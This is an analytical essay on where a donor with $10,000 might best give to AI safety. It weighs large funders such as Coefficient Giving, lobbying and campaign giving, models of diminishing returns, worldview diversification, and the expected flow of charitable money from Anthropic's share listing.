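Founders can apply for pre-seed money before they have set up a legal entity, and they can seek a new grant before the current one runs out. Coefficient Giving also decides faster than it used to. It reported in September that it had approved $10 million for a mathematicians' AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation.

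A new group that needs $500,000 to work on catastrophic AI risk should therefore apply to Tailwind before it asks small donors. But the programme doesn't cover everyone. Coefficient doesn't expect to answer every submission, may stop accepting them if too many arrive, and says that people outside the United States can wait longer for their money. Tailwind's smallest grant is also 20 times the donor's whole budget, which makes it too large for someone who needs $10,000 to spend two months finding out whether an idea works.

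A donor who knows a strong founder may do more good by introducing them to the major funder than by donating. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* offers a bounty for successful referrals, which suggests that the funder values such a referral more than a $10,000 donation.

### Lobbying and elections

US law treats gifts to research and gifts to politics differently. A 501(c)(3) organisation, or c3, can do only limited lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates, but donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A 501(c)(4) organisation, or c4, can lobby without limit and take part in elections as long as its primary purpose is social welfare, but donors can't deduct their gifts to it.

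*Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026) argues that individuals should therefore support c4 groups. Most private foundations, most donor-advised funds (accounts of money already set aside for charity) and employers' matching schemes can't give these groups significant sums. Coefficient can arrange such grants but has mostly avoided them. One exception was a $3 million grant in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress for limits on AI. According to the post, the AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the biggest AI safety c4 spent $310,000.

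That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it covers an entire industry but only one group, and much of the industry's lobbying is unrelated to catastrophic risk. But even ten groups of that size would have spent only about 3 per cent as much as the industry.

Giving to a c4 costs more after tax, so the donor should compare gifts of equal personal cost. From 2026, US donors can't deduct the part of their yearly giving that falls below 0.5 per cent of their income. If D is a gift to a c3, I is income and t is the tax rate at which the donor deducts, the real cost is:

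cost = D − t × (D − 0.005 × I)

The table applies this to donors who itemise their deductions and make no other charitable gifts that year. The last column shows how many times as much good a dollar must do at the c4 for the two gifts to be equally worthwhile.

| Income and tax rate | Gift to a c3 | Real cost, and equivalent c4 gift | Advantage the c4 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000, 24% | $10,000 | $7,840 | 1.28 times |
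| $1 million, 35% | $10,000 | $8,250 | 1.21 times |
| $2 million, 35% | $10,000 | $10,000 | none |
| $5 million, 35% | $1 million | $658,750 | 1.52 times |

State taxes can increase how much more effective a 501(c)(4) must be than a tax-deductible charity to be the better choice. But for a donor with $10,000, losing the deduction is a fairly small obstacle if political work is short of money.

Some political groups are no longer short of money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that the group, a 501(c)(4), had raised $20 million in the previous ten days. Anthropic had given it $20 million earlier. The donor's $10,000 would be about one eight-thousandth of the group's reported total. Another group, ControlAI, accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

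A c3 group can also struggle to raise money for advocacy. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* pointed out that PauseAI US and Palisade, for example, are c3s that still need funds, because large funders mostly dislike that kind of campaigning. So a group's accounts and list of funders are a better guide to whether it needs money than its legal category.

Donors should also find out what a c4 does with its money, because a donation meant for lobbying could end up paying for attack advertisements. A c4 doesn't have to name its donors, and it can pass money to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had channelled at least $5.5 million to super PACs.

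Gifts to candidates are the one area where a billionaire has no advantage over other donors. An individual can give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's main AI safety law, received $186,000 from Anthropic's staff, which would take at least 27 people giving $7,000 each.

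Campaigns prefer this money to help from a super PAC because they can spend it on their own staff, rallies and messages. A super PAC can even hurt the candidate it supports with a misjudged ad. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, estimates that gifts to politicians and political committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best c4s. That figure would depend heavily on the candidate and how close the election was.

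Just after the 2024 elections, Levin advised donors who wanted to support candidates to save their money for later opportunities. The same advice applies in December 2026, now that the midterm elections are over, unless the donor expects AI to change so much before the next elections that waiting would be a mistake. Only US citizens and permanent residents can give to campaigns, and the Federal Election Commission publishes the names of people who give a campaign more than $200.

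### Projects waiting for someone to assess them

Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while the team making them roughly tripled. In November 2025 the team still had only three grant investigators, or about one for every $47 million. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, said the grants had done about as much good per dollar as before.

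If Coefficient funded more projects as its team grew, without lowering its standards, then either more good projects happened to appear at the same time or it had been leaving good projects unfunded for lack of staff. The second explanation is probably at least partly right. Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting such research before Coefficient caught up.

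Parts of this gap soon closed. In January 2025, Todd named FAR.AI as one of the technical groups that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments from Coefficient and several other funders, all made during 2025. Anyone who gave to FAR.AI in December 2025 because of Todd's list was probably too late to fill the gap he had described.

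Muehlhauser was still asking for applicants in May 2026. He wrote that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have directed usually go unspent for another year. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wondered why Coefficient couldn't just give the money away. He could immediately name five groups, including METR and the fellowship programme MATS, that could each put another $10 million to good use.

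Muehlhauser offered four reasons why a good group might still need money, and each has different consequences for a small donor.

| Why the group still needs money | What a gift probably does |
|---|---|
| It wants a wider range of donors | Raises its budget and makes it less dependent on Coefficient |
| Its extra work would be useful but falls below Coefficient's bar | Raises its budget, but does less good than Coefficient's marginal grant if Coefficient is right |
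| It has found new uses for money since its last grant | Pays for growth sooner, but may reduce the next grant |
| Coefficient has not yet reached it in the queue | Pays for the work sooner, but may reduce the eventual grant |

He added that sometimes Coefficient had just approved a huge grant and the news hadn't spread. In that case, a gift based on old information may do little.

Other funders are short of time too. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications left after an initial filter. The fund expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer than that, and would have been happy for the groups he favoured to get many times more money.

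Small donors may not find it easy to choose well where the professionals can't, because they also have limited time and lack the private information that funders get from grantees. Levin thought people who work in AI safety were best placed to help, because they hear about projects before funders do and can judge them better than most donors. Someone who has worked with a researcher for two years already knows things that a grantmaker would need days to find out.

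### What a refusal shows

Coefficient turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees and expects to keep refusing some good ones. Muehlhauser has written that most outsiders' guesses about its reasons are wrong. Very often, he said, Coefficient thinks the work is good but better suited to another funder, or it has other priorities that quarter.

A refusal by Coefficient is still some evidence against a project, and it is stronger evidence if Coefficient investigated the project thoroughly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a donor thought a project had a 50 per cent chance of being good before learning of the refusal. If Coefficient is too busy to look closely, it might refuse 60 per cent of good projects and 90 per cent of weak ones, and the chance falls to 40 per cent. If it investigated thoroughly, it might refuse only 20 per cent of good projects and 95 per cent of weak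 ones, and the chance falls to about 17 per cent. The donor should therefore find out how far the application got.

Several refusals are stronger evidence against a project than one, provided the funders judged independently. If four funders have studied a project and said no, a donor who likes it may just be the most optimistic of the five. The risk is greater with projects that could do harm, such as a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against AI safety. Muehlhauser said he knew of specific information that made him doubtful about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees. Outsiders usually don't hear such information unless they ask.

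Approval isn't proof of quality either. One commenter on his post called Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

### How much better the remaining opportunities are

In October 2025, Coefficient wrote that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. In the running example, those opportunities would be worth 1.2 to 3 per dollar, compared with 1 for an undisplaced gift to the laboratory.

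Coefficient was trying to recruit partners, which is a reason for caution about its estimate. It also made the offer to people who give at least $250,000 a year, for whom its staff would search for suitable grants. Someone with $10,000 to give would have to find the opportunities without that help. The estimate also partly reflects the matching money that some gifts attract, so a donor who has already used a negative displacement rate would count that money twice by also multiplying the result by 2 to 5.

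The estimate has some support. Todd's figure of 1.5 to 3 times came from a different fund, and Coefficient admitted that its own last dollars were doing less good than other donors' money could. But both pieces of evidence date from 2025. According to the bulletin, the field's funding has roughly tripled since then, and much of the new money has gone to groups that donors already knew about.

In September 2026, Alexander wrote on the blog Astral Codex Ten that billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered". He made exceptions for some partisan organisations and especially candidates, who can't accept certain kinds of institutional money. Four months earlier, he had named five well-known groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. Coefficient made its large commitments in August, between the two statements.

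Mowshowitz's experience seems to contradict this, but he was describing over 200 applications, many from groups that few donors would have heard of. The two accounts are consistent if the remaining gaps are mostly in projects that take work to find. A multiple of 2 to 5 is therefore plausible if the donor with $10,000 gives to a small project they know first-hand, or to a policy group that needs their particular kind of support. It is much less plausible if they give to a famous laboratory, or to a group on a year-old public list of recommendations.

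### Questions to put to the charity

A charity can usually tell a donor which kind of gap it has, and its answers are easier to check if the donor asks about specific events.

- **Has it applied to Coefficient in the past year, and how far did the application get?** A rejection after several interviews should worry a donor more than an unanswered form. If the charity never applied because it assumed that Good Ventures had ruled out its area, the assumption may be out of date.
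- **Which other funders have turned it down, and can the donor speak to one of them?** A charity doesn't have to agree, but a funder may mention problems that the charity wouldn't.
- **Whose money can't it accept, and why?** A group that needs independence from AI companies should be able to say which gifts it would refuse.
- **What would $10,000 pay for, and what would happen if the money came six months later?** If nothing would change, the project isn't urgent, and a larger funder may have time to reach it.
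- **Has it applied to Project Tailwind or to Lightcone Commons, whose second round should finish in January 2027?** If a decision is due within weeks, the donor can offer to pay only if the answer is no.
- **If it is a c4, how much does it spend on lobbying, and does it give money to other political groups?** The donor can compare the answer with its lobbying disclosures and with the contributions that super PACs report.

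## How far one funder's priorities should move money between causes

Even if a donor finds an AI safety project that Coefficient will never fund, their $10,000 may be needed more for farm animals or malaria nets. Simnegar advised donors to favour the cause they think large funders neglect most. How much this advice should change a donor's choice depends on how much a large funder's money lowers the value of the next dollar given to the same cause.

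A simple model of marginal value is:

marginal value = w × F^(−k)

F is the cause's total funding from all donors. The weight w combines the problem's importance with how much progress money can buy. The exponent k sets how quickly returns fall as funding grows. If k is 0, each extra dollar does the same amount of good, while if k is 1, doubling the funding halves the good the next dollar does.

The formula doesn't depend on who gives the money. A billion dollars from Good Ventures lowers the marginal value of AI safety work as much as a billion dollars from a government would, if both pay for similar work. Apart from displacement, a large funder matters to someone choosing between causes mainly because it raises F.

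### The size of the shift

Suppose a cause receives $1.1 billion a year and a funder adds $500 million. If k is 1, marginal value falls to 1.1/1.6 of its old level, a drop of 31 per cent. If k is 0.5, the drop is 17 per cent. An alternative that did 80 per cent as much good per dollar before the increase would now do more good per dollar than the cause if k is 1, but not if k is 0.5. An alternative that did half as much good would still do less in both cases.

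| k | Fall in marginal value when funding rises from $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion | Advantage in w that a cause needs if it has ten times the funding | Growth in funding that halves marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 10 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 23% | 5 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 17% | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.375 | 13% | 2.4 times | 6.3 times |

In the running example, a gift to the laboratory that displaces no other funding does twice as much good as the alternative. If the value of a gift to the laboratory falls in line with the whole field's, the two would be equal once AI safety funding grew from about $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion at k = 1, or to $6.8 billion at k = 0.5.

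Coefficient supplies between 55 and 75 per cent of the field's money. If that money disappeared and nobody replaced it, the next dollar would become 2.2 to 4 times as valuable at k = 1, and 1.5 to 2 times as valuable at k = 0.5. So a donor who would value a dollar to AI safety five times as much as a dollar to any other cause if Coefficient gave nothing should still rank AI safety first today.

The field's recent growth is a better reason to reconsider. The rows of the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. If w had stayed the same, that growth would lower marginal value by 69 per cent at k = 1 and 44 per cent at k = 0.5. But w has probably changed, because AI has advanced so quickly.

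The result also depends on whether F is this year's funding or all funding to date. If F is the total and a cause has already received $5 billion, another $500 million would lower marginal value by only 9 per cent at k = 1. The total makes more sense for research, because its results last, while annual funding makes more sense when a field is limited by how many good people it can hire in a year.

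Causes can differ in w by far more than any of these amounts. Part of w is tractability, the share of a problem that doubling its resources is expected to solve. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability usually varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between the problems people bother to analyse. If doubling the money normally solves 10 per cent of a problem, a problem one-tenth as tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the money, to get equally far, and few solvable problems are that difficult.

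Importance varies more because it depends on moral judgements. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) compared bed nets, which saved a year of human life for about $100, with campaigns that freed over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25 per cent better, a year of hen life costs about one cent. For someone who values hens and humans equally, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values a human 100 times as much as a hen would still favour the campaigns by a factor of 100, while someone who thinks hens have no moral importance would give the campaigns nothing. These differences are far larger than a 31 per cent change in marginal value.

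### How fast returns fall

The usual argument for k = 1 comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt, in essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Imagine a field with ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable to solve. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve the first ten with $10 million, the next ten with another $100 million, and the last ten with another $1 billion. Each set of ten costs ten times as much as the one before, so the total good grows with the logarithm of funding (F), and the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/F.

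This result holds only if the problems vary widely in difficulty and their difficulty isn't strongly linked to the benefits of solving them. It also assumes that no single solution is worth far more than the rest. That may be false in AI safety if one reliable method of controlling advanced systems would remove most of the danger. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail near the beginning and end of a field.

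Returns fall more slowly if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Doubling total spending from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut marginal value by a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to a k of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, close to the 2 expected under the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the decline was slower mostly because the model used a fixed list of problems, since researchers tend to discover new questions as a real field grows.

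Some historical evidence fits the logarithmic rule. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's finding that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while spending on science grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States followed a similar pattern, though regulation and other changes may explain part of it. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to scientific fields with the total number. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, but in new fields it grew with the square root, which implies k = 0.5. AI safety is young enough for the second result to be relevant. However, counting good researchers measures progress only indirectly, and none of this evidence comes from charity.

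A different argument starts from the opportunities available to donors. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the amount of money that can do at least x units of good per dollar is proportional to x^(−α), the value of the next dollar falls as F^(−1/α), so k is 1/α. If a funder can spend twice as much by halving its standards, k is 1. If it can spend four times as much, k is 0.5. The formula can't hold all the way down to zero funding, where it would make the first dollar infinitely valuable.

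According to the same post, Open Philanthropy used a k of 0.375 for GiveWell's programmes in 2021, but assumed logarithmic returns by default. Its recent decisions allow a rough check of the 0.375 figure. In July 2026, Coefficient halved its global health bar and raised its allocation to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, 5.7 times as much. If the bar measures the value of the last grant, these changes imply a k of about 0.4. The true figure is probably higher, because GiveWell also has other donors, so its total funding grew by a smaller factor.

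Observed changes in marginal cost-effectiveness have also been modest in global health. In Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving*, Open Philanthropy's Favaloro estimated in 2022 that new donors were lowering GiveWell's marginal cost-effectiveness by 20 to 30 per cent. At k = 0.375, a rough doubling of funding would produce a fall of that size.

A low k is more plausible for malaria nets than for research, because a programme that has covered one district can move to the next. For the same reason, a broad cause usually has a lower k than any project within it.

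In 2016, Karnofsky guessed that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk. With this formula, total good grows as F^(1−k), so his guess implies a k of about 0.7. He was thinking of budgets of tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected returns to fall steeply beyond that.

Later events are hard to reconcile with that guess unless w has risen. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, yet Hazell said they did about as much good per dollar as before. If Coefficient supplied nearly all the money, marginal value should have fallen by more than half at k = 0.7. Hazell was judging his own team's grants, and average value per dollar can stay the same while the last grants get worse. But AI progress also created new things to fund, and Coefficient hired people who could find them.

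For AI safety, a k between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it. If a donor's ranking of causes depends on which value in that range they use, they should treat the causes as roughly tied.

### Why $10,000 should usually go to one cause

The donor's own gift is far too small to change which cause is best, unless the two causes began almost exactly equal. Adding $10,000 to $1.7 billion lowers marginal value by about 0.0006 per cent at k = 1, so if AI safety is the better choice for the first dollar, it is still the better choice for the ten-thousandth. *Concave and convex altruism* compares small donors to "price-takers", buyers whose purchases are too small to move the market price. It adds that researching a cause takes the same work however large the gift, which is another reason to give to only one.

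Small projects are an exception. If a donor has $10,000 to give and a researcher needs only $6,000 to finish an experiment, the other $4,000 should go elsewhere, though the donor can usually find another use for it within the same cause.

Moral uncertainty does not automatically justify splitting a gift. A donor who is 60 per cent confident that future generations matter as much as people alive today can include that probability in the weight they give each cause. One cause will still rank highest, and the whole gift should go to it.

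That calculation requires a common scale for different moral views, and there may not be one. In an example Open Philanthropy gave in 2018, the same probabilities favour different causes depending on the unit of measurement. Someone has 10 per cent confidence in a view on which a hen's life matters at least 1 per cent as much as a human's, and 90 per cent confidence that hens don't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth at least 0.1 per cent of a human on average. With Karnofsky's figures, hen campaigns would then beat bed nets by a factor of ten. If everything is measured in hen lives instead, a human is worth at most 100 hens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and bed nets win.

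If no unit is the right one, the donor might treat the two views as two people with a claim on the money and give each a share. Karnofsky thought that diversifying made no sense for someone who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year. His main reasons for diversifying were diminishing returns and the benefits of having expert staff in many causes, neither of which applies to a small donor. But the problem with units is just as serious for $10,000 as for $10 billion, and a donor who finds it convincing can reasonably split the gift. Rethink Priorities, a research group, has launched a Cross-Cause Fund that splits pooled donations this way, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*.

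Splitting a donation can also make sense if it keeps the donor motivated to give. In the running example, the donor values a dollar for malaria nets a fifth as much as a dollar for the laboratory, so moving $1,000 to nets loses as much value as giving the laboratory $800 less. The move is worthwhile if seeing a concrete result makes the donor at least 8 percentage points more likely to give another $10,000 next year.

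Someone who expects to give for decades may also learn from following charities in several fields, though a few hundred dollars is usually enough to get a charity's updates. Levin suggests that people who want to hedge, or to show others they are sincere, should work out how small a gift would do that and give the rest to reducing AI risk.

### When the funder shares the donor's values

A funder that always moves money to its best use will keep raising F in a promising cause until the last dollar there does no more good than it would elsewhere. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) calls this equalising marginal philanthropic returns. If k is 1 and the funder thinks AI safety has ten times the w of farm animal welfare, it will keep adding money until AI safety has ten times the funding.

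A donor with the same values and the same view of the facts would then be indifferent between the two causes. The funder has already taken AI safety's importance and large budget into account, so neither would give the donor a reason to favor one cause over the other. The donor could do better only by knowing something the funder doesn't, for example that a particular researcher is unusually good.

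Coefficient Giving does not equalise returns across everything it funds. It says the method in Oehlsen's essay belongs to its Global Health and Wellbeing portfolio. Even there, the method for valuing grants covers only benefits to humans. Open Philanthropy explained that it used worldview diversification instead of a single scale for farm animals and the far future.

### When the donor and the funder disagree

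Suppose a funder gives AI safety a weight of 10 and farm animal welfare a weight of 1, and has divided its money so that, by those weights, the next dollar does equal good in either cause. A donor agrees about AI safety but gives animal welfare a weight of 3. By the donor's values, the next dollar for animals does three times as much good as the next dollar for AI safety. The donor should therefore give to animals, despite thinking that AI safety is more than three times as important.

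A different donor might rate AI safety 30 times as highly as animal welfare. This donor should give to AI safety, even though the funder already gives it ten times as much money as animal welfare, because the next dollar there would still do three times as much good.

In both cases, a cause's advantage is its ratio of the donor's w to the funder's w, relative to the same ratio for the other cause. The value of k doesn't matter because the funder has already adjusted its spending for diminishing returns. Simnegar's advice is right here if "underfunded" means underfunded by the donor's values, rather than less funded than AI safety or ranked lower by the funder. A donor who worries about AI more than Coefficient does should still regard AI safety as underfunded.

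The funder can undo some of this by shifting its own money in response, though separate budgets make that less likely.

### Budgets divided by worldview

Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs, partly moral and partly factual, that favours one kind of giving. Worldview diversification means spending substantial sums on each worldview the funder finds plausible, instead of spending everything on its best guess.

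He illustrates part of the case with ten worldviews, one of which offers opportunities five times as good as those in each of the other nine. If one share of money does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, spreading ten shares evenly produces nine units from the ordinary worldviews and five from the best, or 14 in total. Putting all ten shares into the best worldview produces only 10 units, because ten times the money does only twice as much good. With the same rate of diminishing returns, the highest possible total is about 15.7 units, which requires giving the best worldview slightly over half of the money.

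This argument still compares worldviews on one scale. Karnofsky adds another for cases where that is impossible. Before they know who will be rich, people with different values might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others should spend some of it on everyone's causes. With ten causes, the rich person's favourite would get a tenth of the money and still achieve half as much good as it would with all of it, while each of the others would gain a lot. The agreement would not apply to someone with $10,000, who does not have far more money than the others.

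Open Philanthropy also wanted to fund exceptional opportunities that a single scale would reject. In its 2018 example, each dollar spent on hens does as much good as improving five years of human life, while ordinary health charities spend $500 to improve one year. A new treatment could improve two million years of human life for $1 million, or two years per dollar. This is 1,000 times better than the usual health grant but less than half as good as helping hens. A funder using a single scale would turn it down, but Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for funding it.

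These reasons led to separate budgets for different worldviews. Around 10 per cent would probably go to "straightforward charity", meaning work that helps people in need without relying on speculative claims, while policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. The policy is still in use. In late 2025, Jeremy Klemin wrote in Coefficient's newsletter a list of explanations of ideas essential to its grantmaking, which included one of worldview diversification.

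The change also affected what Karnofsky called the "last dollar", which goes to the last and least valuable grant a funder ever makes. Money saved today will eventually fund that grant, so a grant today is worthwhile only if it does more good than that one. By the 2015 standard of cash for very poor people, a grant that helped Americans had to produce benefits worth about 100 times its cost. Under worldview diversification, each pot has its own last dollar, so the last dollar for AI safety need not do as much good as the last dollar for hens or malaria nets.

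Returns can therefore remain very unequal when judged by an individual donor's values. In 2026, Coefficient is committing roughly $1 billion each to AI safety and to GiveWell's health programmes. Someone confident that AI safety is 100 times as valuable would want a far less even split and should give to AI safety. The funder limited its AI safety budget partly because it takes other worldviews seriously, and this donor does not share its doubts. By the same reasoning, someone confident that hens matter a great deal should give to farm animal welfare. A donor who shares the funder's uncertainty has much less reason to prefer either cause.

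### Animal welfare or existential risk

Levin thinks individuals, including donors, should specialise. Few people would do better by working part-time in five causes than by learning one properly, but it would be terrible for a whole society to work on a single problem. At some size between one person and a whole society, diminishing returns start to outweigh the benefits of specialising.

The argument for specialising is a good reason not to spread $10,000 thinly, but it doesn't show that the cause should be AI safety. A veterinarian who has followed farm animal charities for ten years has the same reason to specialise in those. Levin's case for AI safety is strongest for people who work in the field, because they would lose the advantage of their knowledge by donating elsewhere.

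The donor and blogger Michael Dickens faced this choice in 2024. For over a decade, Dickens had leaned towards the view that the long-term future matters most, but had never donated directly to reducing existential risk. He gave instead to animal groups and to research into which causes matter most. Work on existential risk felt wrong to him, partly because people in the field often ignored animals. His view of most of the arguments stayed the same, but he decided that this discomfort had been overriding them and moved his giving to AI policy.

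Dickens was 99 per cent sure that work on the long-term future of animals was far more neglected than work on existential risk. He was 75 per cent confident that existential risk work would do more good if both had equal funding, and 65 per cent confident that it did more good at actual funding levels. The large difference in funding therefore lowered his confidence by only 10 percentage points. He expected returns to fall slowly as funding grew, and thought some of the best parts of the existential risk field had little money.

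A year later, Dickens was less sure that the difference in funding mattered little. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) supposed an 80 per cent chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would also be good for animals, and so a 20 per cent chance that it would not. Work on that risk to animals receives far less than 20 per cent as much money as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to funding (k = 1), the next dollar does more good there than in AI safety.

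The conclusion depends heavily on k. If the animal problem's w is a fifth of AI safety's, then at k = 1 it is the better place to donate whenever its funding is less than 20 per cent of AI safety's. The threshold falls to 4 per cent at k = 0.5 and to about 1.4 per cent at k = 0.375. Dickens's view of k has changed a great deal. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns*, he argued in 2016 that nobody could detect diminishing returns in either animal advocacy or work on existential risk, which would put k near zero.

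Dickens still gave to existential risk in 2025. His favorite projects there, such as advocacy for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, were perhaps even more neglected than the animal work. A successful pause would also allow more time to make AI good for animals. As his choice shows, using the total for a whole cause as F can mislead donors when the gift will go to one small part of it. Money for laboratories lowers the value of another dollar for advocacy only if the two do similar work or compete for the same people.

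Giving to animals to offset Coefficient's spending is therefore right for some donors, but only if they also have a fairly high w for animals or consider the causes close in value. Dickens thought present-day animal suffering was far greater in total than human suffering, but he still gave to AI policy because he valued the long-term future so highly.

### The funder's choice as evidence

A large grant raises F, which counts against giving to the same cause. But it may also be a sign that w is higher than the donor thought, since Coefficient's staff have studied the cause for years. A donor should allow for both effects.

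Suppose the donor judges AI safety to have 10 times the w of the best alternative, while Coefficient's staff would put it at 20 times. If the donor trusts both judgements equally, a reasonable compromise is the geometric mean, about 14 times, which raises the donor's estimate by 41 per cent. Coefficient then adds $500 million to the original $1.1 billion. At k = 1, the higher estimate and the added funding almost cancel out, and the next dollar is worth 0.97 times what the donor first thought. At k = 0.5, it is worth 1.17 times as much, so learning about the funder's priority makes the cause slightly more attractive.

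The donor can't infer Coefficient's estimate of w from its budget. The split between worldviews partly reflects the moral views of Moskovitz and Tuna, who make the final decision, and another donor has no special reason to adopt those views. In 2016, Karnofsky also described the organisation's views on such comparisons as tentative and unstable. An ideal allocation recalculated every day would have swung widely, so Open Philanthropy reviewed its allocations about once a year and cut them slowly. Its budget may therefore reflect what it believed some time ago.

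Coefficient's choices are better evidence about facts, such as whether a training programme produces good researchers, than about how much future generations or hens matter. Dickens gives little weight even to its factual judgements. He looked for grantmakers he could defer to and found none he trusted enough, partly because he thinks a large minority of people in AI safety make the problem worse. A donor with less time to investigate may have to defer more.

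Donors can easily count the same evidence twice. A donor who became worried about AI by reading research that Coefficient paid for has already been influenced by some of Coefficient's views, and should raise w by less than 41 per cent on learning that Coefficient funds the cause. Other funders' support adds little evidence if they are following Coefficient's lead. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* raises a similar concern about global health, where a mistake in one dominant funder's method could spread through the whole system.

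The reason for a budget increase also matters. The larger GiveWell allocation was based mainly on expected money, which Coefficient Giving warned might never arrive because it depended on very volatile assets. That kind of increase raises F but gives almost no evidence about w. An increase in a cause's share of the budget is better evidence, especially if the funder explains what it has learned.

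Neglectedness can also be counted twice. Oehlsen treats importance, neglectedness and tractability as ways of estimating cost-effectiveness, not as separate reasons to give. A donor who has already used a low F to calculate a high marginal value should not give the cause extra credit for being neglected. The easiest precaution is to write down an estimate of w before looking up who funds the cause, then adjust it once for any facts the funder knows that the donor didn't.

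## Giving now or after new AI wealth arrives

The donor's $10,000 may do less good a year from now, because a lot of new money could reach AI safety by then. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a share sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and its founders and staff have promised much of their stock to charity. The donor can give in December, or invest the money and give once it is clearer where the new wealth is going.

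### What Anthropic and its people have promised

Anthropic has put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to its announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to established charities or pay particular groups of people directly. The fund could, for example, work on the effect of AI on jobs, but the announcement rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

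About half of the staff have pledged shares to charity through a scheme in which the company adds one or three shares for each one pledged, depending on how long the employee has worked there. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion.

The seven founders have separately pledged 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will get the money or when.

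All of this is stock, so its value changes daily. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the price fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. It closed at $126.00 on 4 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

| Promise | Value at $73.85 | Value at $83 | Value at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $63 billion | $70 billion | $107 billion |
| Staff pledges | $18 billion | $20 billion | $31 billion |
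| Company match | $41 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Founders' pledges | $100 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |

The total was about $220 billion at the low point and nearly $380 billion nine days later. The higher price may also enlarge the fund, because Anthropic's board can add another 2 per cent of the company for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value. TechCrunch reported that the starting point is the offer price, which would put the first such rise at $124.50 a share, just below the latest close. The board doesn't have to add anything, and Anthropic hasn't yet explained how it will measure the rise.

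### When the money can move

Charities can't yet benefit from most of the pledged shares, because the owners agreed not to sell them or give them away for a period after the listing. Staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most staff must schedule each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60 days. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by KSL, that many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

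According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the largest single release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after Anthropic reports its first-quarter 2027 results, or on 17 May at the latest. The founders may have to keep most of their shares until November 2027.

Even so, some of the money could already be available to donate. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that staff, former staff and directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Those shares were worth about $31 billion at that day's closing price. If they sold them all and gave 1 per cent of the proceeds to AI safety, the field would gain about $300 million, more than a sixth of its 2026 funding.

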